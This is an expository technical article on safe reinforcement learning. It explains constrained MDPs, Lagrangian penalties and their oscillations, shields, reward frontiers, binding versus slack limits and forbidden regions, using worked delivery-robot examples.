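# Safety constraints on the reward frontier and safety constraints that mark forbidden regions

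## Rewards, costs and limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Designers usually want more than reward, such as a robot arm that does not strain its motors or a car that keeps its distance. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that adds these demands as limits. Some limits reduce the reward the agent can earn, while others only exclude behaviour that never earned anything extra. This difference affects how firmly a limit holds once nobody is enforcing it.

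Suppose a delivery robot in an office building earns reward for each parcel it brings to a desk. It has two rules: do not exceed one metre per second, and never enter the stairwell. Driving faster means more parcels per hour, so training that raises reward also raises the robot's speed, and only enforcement of the speed limit counteracts this. If enforcement weakens, the robot can earn more reward by speeding. A robot trained only on deliveries would gain nothing by entering the stairwell, even without the rule, because all the desks are on one floor, there is nobody in the stairwell to deliver to, and a fall would end the shift.

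Whether a safety constraint reduces reward is a separate question from whether it limits a quantity or forbids a region. The ban on the stairwell landing would reduce deliveries every day if the landing were the shortest way to half the desks. The speed limit would not reduce reward if the motor could not exceed 0.8 metres per second. Determining whether a constraint reduces reward requires some formal tools.

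### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting: for each state of the world it gives the probability of each action. The return is the reward that adds up over time, and J_r(π) is its expected value when the agent follows π:

J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest J_r.

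Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal. At each step the environment also produces a cost, which measures whatever the designers want less of: contact with a hazard, wear on a joint, time spent over the speed limit. The expected total cost J_c(π) adds up in the same way as the return. The cost limit d is the largest expected total that a policy may incur. The problem is then to

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

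This is a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. Eitan Altman gave the framework its standard treatment in 1999, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the prevalent formalism in the field.

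Cost is not part of the quantity being maximized, so among policies that meet the limit, the formulation does not favor those with a wider margin. The best policy may also have to randomize. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a fixed choice of action in each state can overshoot a limit that a mixture can meet exactly. Suppose a robot has a fast route with an expected cost of 40 and a slow, less rewarding one with a cost of 10, and the limit is 25. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected cost of exactly 25 and more return than the slow route alone. The mixture uses the whole allowance, as the best policies do whenever a limit lowers the achievable return.

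### Penalties, prices and shields

The simplest way to impose a limit is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a number λ, replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm. The right λ solves the constrained problem, but it is hard to find. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost for leaving a permitted zone narrower than the circle. No walls kept it inside the zone. With λ set to 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred massive costs. With λ set to 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

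A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty that adjusts itself during training. After each round, the algorithm estimates the policy's cost and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. With η = 0.05 and a limit of 25, a policy whose cost is 45 raises λ by 1, and one whose cost is 15 lowers it by 0.5, though never below zero. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation, and works through a case. A drone that provides network service can fly to a crowded area at high power or hover where it is. Compared with the drone's average behaviour in that state, flying over brings 5.2 more units of reward and 1.4 more units of delay cost, and hovering brings 2.8 and 0.2. At a price of 4 the scores come to 5.2 − 5.6 = −0.4 and 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0, so hovering wins. At a price of zero it would lose.

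The multiplier λ reacts to violations, so the penalty tends to come late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the update rule adds up past violations, so it keeps raising λ while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. The policy becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the cost climbs again. In one of their runs, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. They damped the oscillations by adding terms that respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is rising. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a related lag to the mathematics of the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier stays at zero until the mean cost passes the limit, so the penalty starts only after a violation.

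When Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot using a multiplier, it roughly respected its cost limit until about the 350th round of training. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier does not solve the problem in general. In the simpler tasks, where the agent was a single moving point, an initial value of 1,000 kept the agent within its limit but could substantially reduce the return.

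A shield restricts the agent's actions and leaves the reward unchanged. In the version that Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the shield checks the agent's selected action against a list of safe actions for the current state and, if it isn't on the list, substitutes one that is safe. A pre-shield gives the agent the list before it chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a grid world with slippery ground and lava. The software computes the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent a yes-or-no mask at each training step. The designer sets the acceptable risk, which determines how far the agent must stay from the lava.

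A shield can ignore the inner workings of the learning algorithm, but somebody must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the paper that introduced shielding, names this requirement as the method's main downside. A floor plan is enough for the stairwell, but nobody has a comparable model for "do not annoy the people in the office".

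Shields also suit absolute bans better than limits on risk. A classical shield, which permits no risk at all, guarantees that an agent starting from a safe state never reaches a bad one, and it never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can offer both guarantees once some probability of disaster is acceptable. In their counterexample, the limit on that probability is one half, and the agent lands with equal chance in one of two states, each offering a fatal action. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. The shield has access only to the state the agent reached, so it cannot distinguish the two policies and must sometimes block the one that complied in order to guarantee safety.

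### The reward frontier

The reward frontier is a curve showing the best return a policy can attain under each possible cost limit. As the limit loosens, the curve can only rise or stay flat, because any policy that meets a tight limit also meets a looser one.

For the delivery robot's speed rule, the horizontal axis is the time per shift that the robot may spend above one metre per second. Each extra minute allows a few more deliveries, so the curve rises until the robot is speeding for the whole shift. For the stairwell rule, the axis is the number of stairwell visits allowed. The best return is the same however many visits are allowed, so the curve is a horizontal line. The slope at a given limit is the return the agent would gain from one more unit of allowance.

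In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated such curves, which they call Pareto frontiers, for eight tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated benchmarks. For each task they trained policies at 25 fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each penalty, and plotted average return against average cost. On a button-pressing task, return rose fairly steadily with cost over the whole range. On a circle-running task, it rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly levelled off. The numerical value of a cost limit is therefore a poor guide to how much it restricts a policy. A limit of 100 would reduce the achievable return on the first task but hardly affect it on the second.

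These measured curves estimate the true frontier from below, because they show only the best returns that one learning algorithm found. In preliminary runs with a second algorithm, Spoor and colleagues got curves of a different shape. The true frontier depends only on the task, so where the two algorithms' curves disagree, at least one algorithm must have missed better policies.

### Limits on an average and limits at every step

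The constrained problem limits only the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy the limit even if some episodes (complete runs of the task) far exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, although the cost in one episode out of ten is four times that limit.

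Trained agents show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, using a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task with a cost limit of 25. The policies' mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. The policies also performed poorly, with a return of 2.9. Three other algorithms achieved returns of about 25 by exceeding the limit even on average.

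The benchmark's speed tasks allow the robot some speeding in each episode, so they are less strict than the term "speed limit" suggests. The cost is 1 for every step on which the robot moves faster than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. With a cost limit of 25, a robot that speeds on 25 steps of every episode fully complies.

Other formulations are stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven in common use. Four of them illustrate the range for a delivery robot, where an episode is one shift and the cost is the number of steps on which the robot is speeding.

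| What the limit covers | What the robot may still do |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Speed through an entire shift now and then, if the other shifts are slow enough |
| Total cost in every episode | Speed for a set number of steps in each shift, and no more |
| Expected cost at each step | Speed at any given moment in a small share of shifts |
| Cost at every step, with certainty | Nothing above the threshold, ever |

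According to *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), the defining difference between a step-wise limit and a cumulative one is that under a step-wise limit, a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. Some hazards require this kind of limit. Kushwaha and colleagues mention the torque on a robot's joints, where exceeding the maximum even once can damage the hardware beyond repair, and the minimum distance between an autonomous car and whatever is in front of it.

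The two families of constraints coincide when the cost limit is zero. If a cost is never negative and its expected total is zero, it must be zero at every step, apart from events of probability zero. "Never enter the stairwell" is therefore a limit of d = 0 on the expected number of visits to the stairwell. With any larger d, the robot may enter the stairwell occasionally. Wachi and colleagues include that version too, as a cap on the expected number of visits to unsafe states.

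Whether a limit applies to the average or to every step also affects how to enforce it. The ordinary multiplier responds only to the mean cost, so two policies with the same mean produce the same update, even if they distribute the cost differently across episodes. A limit that must hold at every step usually requires filtering actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to convert a cumulative cost budget into a limit at each step. Its method calculates a ceiling from the remaining budget, the remaining time and the current context, then replaces any action whose cost would exceed that ceiling.

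## When a limit costs reward, and why the best policy uses all of it

A reward-maximizing policy is one that earns the highest return possible without the constraint. The constraint is binding if no reward-maximizing policy satisfies it, so removing it always raises the best attainable return. The constraint is slack if at least one reward-maximizing policy satisfies it, and removing it leaves the best return unchanged.

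These terms describe the problem, not the behaviour of any one policy. A policy can meet a limit with equality, J_c(π) = d, even when the limit is slack. If the delivery robot's motor tops out at exactly the speed limit of one metre per second, the robot may drive at the limit all day, but removing the limit would not increase its reward.

An agent may also violate a slack constraint. Suppose two routes to a desk are equally quick and one crosses a wet floor. A ban on the wet floor is slack because one of the best policies avoids it, but an agent trained only on deliveries may settle on either route.

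### A robot with two speeds

A simplified delivery robot works a shift of 1,000 steps. A fast step gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, while a slow step gives a reward of 6 and no cost. Without discounting, a policy that takes k fast steps on average has an expected return of 6,000 + 4k and an expected cost of k. If cost is not limited, the best policy takes only fast steps and has a return of 10,000.

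| Cost limit | Best return | Unused allowance | Gain from one more unit of allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 4 |
| 25 | 6,100 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |

Limits of 0 and 25 are binding. Limits of 1,000 and 1,500 are slack, even though the best policy reaches the limit of 1,000 exactly.

The last column gives the slope of the reward frontier, known as the shadow price. It is also the value of the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, written λ\*. The rule known as complementary slackness connects it to the unused allowance:

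λ\*(d − J_c(π\*)) = 0,

where π\* is a best policy under the limit. A positive price therefore implies that nothing is left over, and a leftover implies a price of zero. At a limit of exactly 1,000 the frontier has a kink, with a slope of 4 on the left and 0 on the right, and every multiplier from 0 to 4 is optimal. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026), which deals with a different constrained problem, relies on the same general fact: any slope between the left and right derivatives will serve.

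The shadow price also measures how much the agent could gain from each step over the limit. A robot that ignores the limit of 25 earns 4 more for each extra fast step, or up to 3,900 more per shift. If a fast step earned 6.1 instead of 10, the limit would still be binding, but the shadow price would be 0.1 and a whole shift of speeding would earn only 97.5 more. Experiments are needed to tell whether a trained agent pursues the extra reward once enforcement ends.

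### The boundary theorem

Under both binding limits in the table, the best policy uses its entire allowance. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if a limit on expected discounted cost is binding and at least one policy meets it, every best policy under the limit has J_c = d. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the best policy is chosen from all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

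The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that some best policy under the limit, π\*, costs less than d.
2. Let π_r be a policy that maximizes return without the limit. Because the limit is binding, π_r costs more than d. It also earns strictly more than π\*. If the two earned the same, π\* would be a reward-maximizing policy that meets the limit, and the limit would be slack.
3. Mix the two policies, with weight w on π_r and 1 − w on π\*. The mixture earns (1 − w)J_r(π\*) + wJ_r(π_r), which is more than J_r(π\*) for any w above zero.
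4. The mixture costs (1 − w)J_c(π\*) + wJ_c(π_r). This stays within d as long as w is at most (d − J_c(π\*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π\*)). The numerator is the unused allowance, which is positive by assumption, so some positive w qualifies.
5. The mixture meets the limit and earns more than π\*, so π\* was not a best policy after all.

Suppose someone proposes 15 fast steps as the best policy for the two-speed robot under a cost limit of 25. This policy has a cost of 15 and earns 6,060. The policy that always drives fast has a cost of 1,000 and earns 10,000. A mixture of the two can give the always-fast policy a weight w of up to 10/985, or about 1%. At that weight, the mixture has a cost of exactly 25 and earns 6,060 + (10/985) × 3,940 = 6,100, so the proposed policy is not the best.

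Tossing a weighted coin before each shift would produce this mixture, but the theorem requires a single stationary policy, which the proof obtains from occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are weighted sums of these shares, and any average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) constructs that policy by choosing each action in a state with probability equal to the action's share of the time spent in that state.

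Mixing also makes the frontier concave. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) mix the best policies for two different limits. The result meets the limit halfway between the two and earns at least the average of their returns. Each further unit of allowance therefore adds no more return than the one before it, so the shadow price is highest where the limit is tightest.

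Fan and colleagues also consider a policy that is still short of the limit during training. Let u be its unused allowance, and let g_r and g_c be the gradients of return and cost, the directions in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise each of them fastest. If the parameters move along g_c far enough to spend a fraction β of the allowance, the return changes by approximately

βu⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²,

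where ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is the dot product of the gradients. The change is a gain if the dot product is positive and u is small enough for the approximation to hold. For the two-speed robot, let the only parameter be the probability of a fast step. The gradients are then 4,000 and 1,000, and the ratio is 4. A policy with 15 fast steps that spends half of its 10 unused units gains 0.5 × 10 × 4 = 20. If the dot product is negative, spending more of the allowance lowers the return. A robot can incur costs in unprofitable ways, for example by bumping into furniture.

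They built an algorithm on this result. It raises reward along directions that leave the cost unchanged, and separately pushes the cost toward d from either side, so by design it raises the cost of a policy that is too cautious. On one navigation benchmark, it earned more reward than two existing methods, which stayed well below the limit. The design makes sense only when the limit is binding, because under the assumptions of their convergence proof, the cost approaches d whether or not the extra cost earns any reward. For example, a robot that is allowed three stairwell visits but gains nothing from them would learn to make all three.

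### Why no fixed penalty picks out the limit

With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, a fast step earns the two-speed robot 10 − λ and a slow step earns it 6. If λ is below 4, the best policy always drives fast, for a total cost of 1,000. If λ is above 4, the best policy always drives slowly, for a total cost of 0. If λ is exactly 4, both kinds of step earn 6, so every policy scores the same, whether it takes 25 fast steps or 1,000. No fixed penalty therefore makes the policy with 25 fast steps better than all the others.

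In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of straight segments that meet at corners. For most penalties, the optimal policy is at a corner. A limit that falls between two corners requires a mixture of the policies at those corners, and the only penalty that makes this mixture optimal also makes every other point on the segment optimal.

This is consistent with the proof by Paternain and colleagues that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap. With the right multiplier λ, the best value of J_r − λ(J_c − d) equals the best return under the limit. (The proof requires bounded rewards and some policy that meets the limit with room to spare.) For the robot, λ = 4 and d = 25 do give 6,100, but they give it for every policy. The right multiplier therefore gives the best return possible under the limit without determining which policy the agent should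 follow.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move equally often, every strategy breaks even on average, but only playing each move equally often at random leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. The post also argues that the problem is general. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning it takes a fixed action in each state, but some constrained problems have only randomized best policies. Building the constraint into the reward produces an ordinary problem, so maximizing the new reward may yield a deterministic policy that is wrong for the original problem.

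*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two requirements. A robot monitors two areas that connect only through a base. From the base it must move to one of the areas, and from an area it may stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each area, and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

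Suppose the designer replaces the requirements with rewards: 1 for each step at the base and an adjustable weight for each step in an area. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two areas. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot enters that area and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, all policies earn the same. The coin-tossing policy is among the best only in this last case, where the reward does not favor it over any other policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that fixed rewards for states and actions cannot express every goal in a class that includes constrained problems.

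Outside reinforcement learning the failure can be worse. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in deep learning and use the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. With a penalty below 1 on sin x, the minimum lies at π/2, which violates the constraint. With a penalty above 1, it lies at 0, which is far too cautious. At exactly 1 the two endpoints tie, and neither is the solution. For ε = 0.6, the optimal multiplier is 0.75, the slope of the trade-off curve there, but with this penalty the solution has the worst score in the whole interval. This happens because the trade-off curve is concave, and a fixed penalty needs a convex one when minimizing. Neural networks do not guarantee convex curves in general. Constrained reinforcement learning has them only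 because policies can be mixed.

Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A self-adjusting multiplier hit the target at 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. Even if it had, they object that lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement in a way that can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision.

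### Why the multiplier oscillates

Since no constant λ selects the policy with 25 fast steps, an algorithm that adjusts λ has no stable stopping point. Suppose the two-speed robot switches to the best policy for the current λ before every shift, and λ has a step size of 0.001. A fast shift has a cost of 1,000 and raises λ by 0.975. A slow shift has a cost of 0 and lowers λ by 0.025. If λ starts at 3.99, the robot speeds for one shift, which raises λ to 4.965, and then drives slowly for 39 shifts until λ is back at 3.99. Over the 40 shifts, its average cost is 25 and its average return is 6,100. The sequence as a whole is optimal, even though each policy in it either always speeds or never does.

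Real algorithms change the policy gradually, but the cycle can persist. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a simulation with one state and two actions, in which the correct policy takes each action half the time. The policy kept swinging between its two extremes when the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, but it settled on the correct probability after many oscillations when the policy changed more slowly. According to the post, nearly all papers that use two speeds make the multiplier the slower one, as in the run that failed to settle.

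In Stooke and colleagues' oscillating run, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned controller that responds only to accumulated error. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues measured an additional delay in a gradient-based run on their monitoring problem. The multiplier crossed the critical value after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000, and the multiplier kept growing in between.

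In 2019 Paternain and colleagues concluded that multiplier methods converge to the optimal solution. Two years later the same four researchers, now with Calvo-Fullana as first author, used the monitoring problem to show that the policies need not converge to an optimal one. They could guarantee only the long-run average of the behaviour while the multiplier keeps updating. Their remedy is to continue the updates after training, so compliance depends on the updates never being switched off. The policy receives the current multipliers as an input, which shows how far the robot has fallen behind on each requirement.

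*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual guarantee as covering a mixture of all the policies from training. To use this mixture, an engineer would have to store every policy and draw one at random, and the one drawn could violate the limit badly. In practice, engineers deploy the last policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

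Lu and colleagues instead add a squared term to the Lagrangian. Near the limit, the two-speed robot's score at λ = 4 becomes

6,100 − (β/2)(k − 25)²,

where β now sets the weight of the squared term. The tie is gone, and 25 fast steps is the only best choice. The added term depends on the expected cost of the whole policy, so it is not a fixed reward per step, and the result of Zahavy and colleagues does not rule it out. Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes as close as desired to both the best return and the limit, given enough training. Their proof covers small problems with a separate entry for each state and action, and one simple family of larger policies.

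*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses a squared term that acts only during violations. The term is scaled by how steeply the cost responds to changes in the policy, so that the correction is stronger where the cost responds less. Limiting the risk in each state makes the problem harder, because each state needs its own multiplier. A neural network can supply these multipliers, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adjusting the network for one state also changes the multipliers for others, which amplifies the oscillations.

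### Where the boundary theorem stops

The proof depends on being able to mix policies. Suppose the robot must choose one of three routes without randomizing. The routes have 0, 20 and 40 fast steps and returns of 6,000, 6,080 and 6,160. Under a limit of 25 fast steps, the best choice is the 20-step route, which leaves 5 unused. The limit is still binding, because removing it would raise the return to 6,160. The frontier now rises in jumps and its slope at 25 is zero, so a shadow price of zero no longer shows that a limit is slack. With randomization, the robot would take the 20-step route three times out of four and the 40-step route otherwise, averaging 25 fast steps and a return of 6,100.

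There are good reasons to forbid randomization. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, but the paper shows how to compute near-optimal policies efficiently.

The theorem also fails for limits that must hold with certainty. If one policy complies and another does not, choosing between them at random breaks the limit whenever the second is selected, however unlikely that is. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study budgets that the running total of cost may never exceed, such as a car's fuel. They prove that randomizing brings no advantage under such a budget, and that a tiny change in the budget can produce a large jump in the best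 return. Choosing actions becomes a knapsack problem, in which the best packing can leave space that no remaining item fits. If each shortcut uses 20 units of fuel and the tank holds 25, the car can take one shortcut, and the remaining 5 units are not enough for another.

A speed cap at every step behaves similarly. A robot whose gears allow only 0.7 or 1.2 metres per second will drive at 0.7 under a cap of 1, even though the cap is binding. A robot with continuously adjustable speed can drive at the cap in open corridors and slow down at corners where it would otherwise tip over. The cap then limits its speed only in the corridors, and its average speed over the shift stays below 1.

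Finally, the theorem covers all stationary policies, whereas a trained agent is limited to those its network can represent. Suppose a controller has one adjustable parameter, and raising it increases the cost. The return peaks at a cost of 15, dips, and exceeds that peak only after the cost passes the limit of 25. The best permitted setting is then at a cost of 15, which leaves 10 units of the limit unused. Fan and colleagues rule this out only if the controller can match the best return that any stationary policy achieves within the limit.

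Large networks can come close to the desired policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the error by showing that if the action probabilities in every state differ from the desired ones by at most ε in total, the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 0.1, so small errors in each decision can add up over a long horizon. Training may also stop before it reaches the best policy the network can represent. An agent that finishes below its limit is therefore weak evidence that the limit is slack.

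A limit of zero avoids several of these difficulties. For the two-speed robot, any penalty above 4 makes a shift without fast steps the only best policy, so the designer needs only an upper bound on how much reward a unit of cost can add. The multiplier λ also does not cycle. Cost cannot fall below zero, so λ never decreases, and once it exceeds 4 it stays there. The zero limit is still binding, because the first fast step would add 4 to the robot's reward.

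## Forbidden regions and when avoiding them is free

A forbidden region is a set of states or actions that the agent must always avoid, such as being in the stairwell or opening a customer's parcel. A budget gives the agent an allowance to use up, whereas a forbidden region sets the allowance to zero. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) consider budgets natural for quantities such as fuel or total exposure, but not for every limit. When a simulated walker puts too much torque on a joint, the excess is a sign that its gait is deteriorating, not that it has used up part of a supply.

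*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) objects specifically to budgets for catastrophic events. No collision is acceptable when a robot works near people, so a positive limit on collisions misstates the goal. Engineers then tune the limit as if it were a setting of the learning algorithm.

### Regions and caps, binding and slack

Suppose the delivery robot also serves a second building across a courtyard and must go around a flower bed between the two doors. Cutting across the flower bed would save enough time to gain 2 points per trip, so the ban on doing so is binding. The rest of the table covers the stairwell ban and the speed limit.

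| | Binding | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden region | The flower bed, where each crossing would gain 2 points | The stairwell, where there is nobody to deliver to |
| Cap on a quantity | A limit of 1 metre per second for a robot that can drive at 1.2 | The same limit for a robot whose motor cannot exceed 0.8 |

With 40 trips per shift, the flower-bed ban costs the robot 80 points.

A rule can switch between slack and binding even if its wording stays the same. For example, the stairwell ban becomes binding if the office installs a parcel locker on the stairwell landing, and the flower-bed ban becomes slack if the second building closes.

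### Penalties larger than the gain

As with the two-speed robot under a limit of zero, any penalty larger than the gain from crossing keeps the robot out of the flower bed. With a penalty of 1 point per crossing, the best policy still crosses on all 40 trips. With a penalty of 3, it never crosses. Raising the penalty to 300 changes neither the best policy nor its reward, because the robot never incurs the penalty.

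A penalty on a budgeted quantity can be too low or too high. Suppose the robot may speed for three minutes per shift, and successive minutes of speeding gain 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, because the robot speeds in the longest corridors first. With a penalty between 2 and 3 points per minute, the best policy speeds for exactly three minutes. With a penalty of 1.5, it speeds for four minutes, and with a penalty of 3.5, only two. A penalty of 300 stops all speeding, so the robot loses the 12 points it could have gained within its allowance.

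Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove the general result for bans. They consider a deterministic system with a set of failure states, and assume that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed time. Then, for any penalty above some finite level, every best policy avoids failure whenever it can and earns as much as any other policy that avoids failure whenever it can. They also give a counterexample showing that the result no longer holds once the agent may take some risk of failure.

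The necessary penalty depends on the reward as well as the region. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They tested three reward functions with the same failure states. The first rewarded the satellite only for resting at a target point, and any penalty above zero was enough because no path to failure collected any reward. The second rewarded it for being near the target height at any speed, so it could collect reward on its way to failure. This required a penalty of 111, although the reward never exceeded 1 per step. The third subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, and it required a penalty of 136 because staying safe could now yield less reward than failing.

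The theorem describes exactly optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy, since the network's estimates for safe and unsafe states affect each other.

Some training methods discourage an action without excluding it. Milosevic and colleagues treat each violation as if it might end the task, which multiplies the reward from that step onward by a factor below 1. Suppose the factor for crossing the flower bed is 0.9, and the robot can still earn R points by going around or R + 2 by crossing. Crossing is then worth 0.9(R + 2), which is more than R when R is below 18. The robot therefore stays off the flower bed for most of the shift but crosses it near the end, when fewer than 18 points remain. Milosevic and colleagues recommend shields or similar mechanisms for applications that must exclude unsafe actions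 with certainty.

### The viable set

If a robot is heading straight for the stairwell at one metre per second and its brakes can slow it by at most 0.5 metres per second every second, it needs 1²/(2 × 0.5) = 1 metre to stop. If it starts braking any closer than that, it will enter the stairwell however hard it brakes. At half the speed, it needs only 25 centimetres.

The viable set, which Massiani and colleagues call the "viability kernel", contains all states from which at least one policy can avoid the forbidden region forever. In this example, a state combines the robot's position with its speed. An agent that leaves the viable set has not yet broken the rule but is certain to. The agent must therefore avoid a larger area than the rule names, and how much larger depends on its brakes, speed and steering.

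A controller that checks only the immediate future can miss this. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must keep its distance from the car in front, but whose controller checks for a positive gap only at the next time step. At high speed, the car can keep passing the check until no amount of braking will prevent a collision. In a simulated emergency stop, a controller that planned five steps ahead was braking as hard as possible by the fourth step, but the violation was already unavoidable.

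Up to a point, a stricter check at each step enlarges the set of states from which the car stays safe, because it stops the car from driving into danger. Beyond that point, the check rules out states that were safe anyway. Finding the exact boundary is often impractical. According to Yang and colleagues, one leading method does not scale well to complex systems, and versions of it that use neural networks often lack guarantees.

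A longer delay before a failure also raises the penalty needed to prevent it. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near end instead, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls and receives the penalty when it hits the ground. Because of discounting, a later penalty counts for less. With their shelf length and speed, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, 39 if it takes three and 295 if it takes five. They advise penalizing the earlier of two linked events, which here is leaving the shelf.

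Budgets also have a viable set, which *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) constructs by adding the remaining allowance to the state. If the robot may cross the flower bed three times, its allowance reaches zero after the third crossing and the flower bed becomes a forbidden region. The method keeps the expected total cost within the limit, but when outcomes are random it may exclude some policies that would have complied.

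### Keeping a distance from the edge

A policy can obey a ban and still run along the edge of the forbidden region. If the shortest permitted route touches the flower bed, a policy that maximizes reward takes that route, and a small disturbance can then push the robot in. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found in *Viability of Future Actions* that entropy regularization, a common training technique, can add a margin between the route and the region.

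Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Entropy regularization adds a bonus of α times the entropy to the reward at each step, where α is called the temperature. In a state with n safe actions, the entropy of a safe policy is at most ln n. On a grid with four moves, this maximum is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 where all four are safe and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 beside a cliff, where one is fatal. The maximum bonus is therefore about 0.29α lower at each step along the edge, which can make a detour worthwhile.

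The best policies in the grid world did move away from the cliff as the temperature rose, and they took longer to reach the target. Agents were also trained to lean a pendulum towards 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to bring it back up. The higher the training temperature, the closer to upright they held the pendulum, and the stronger the random disturbances to their actions they could withstand, even though training had included no such disturbances. A simulated one-legged robot also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and at high temperatures training sometimes produced a robot that stood still.

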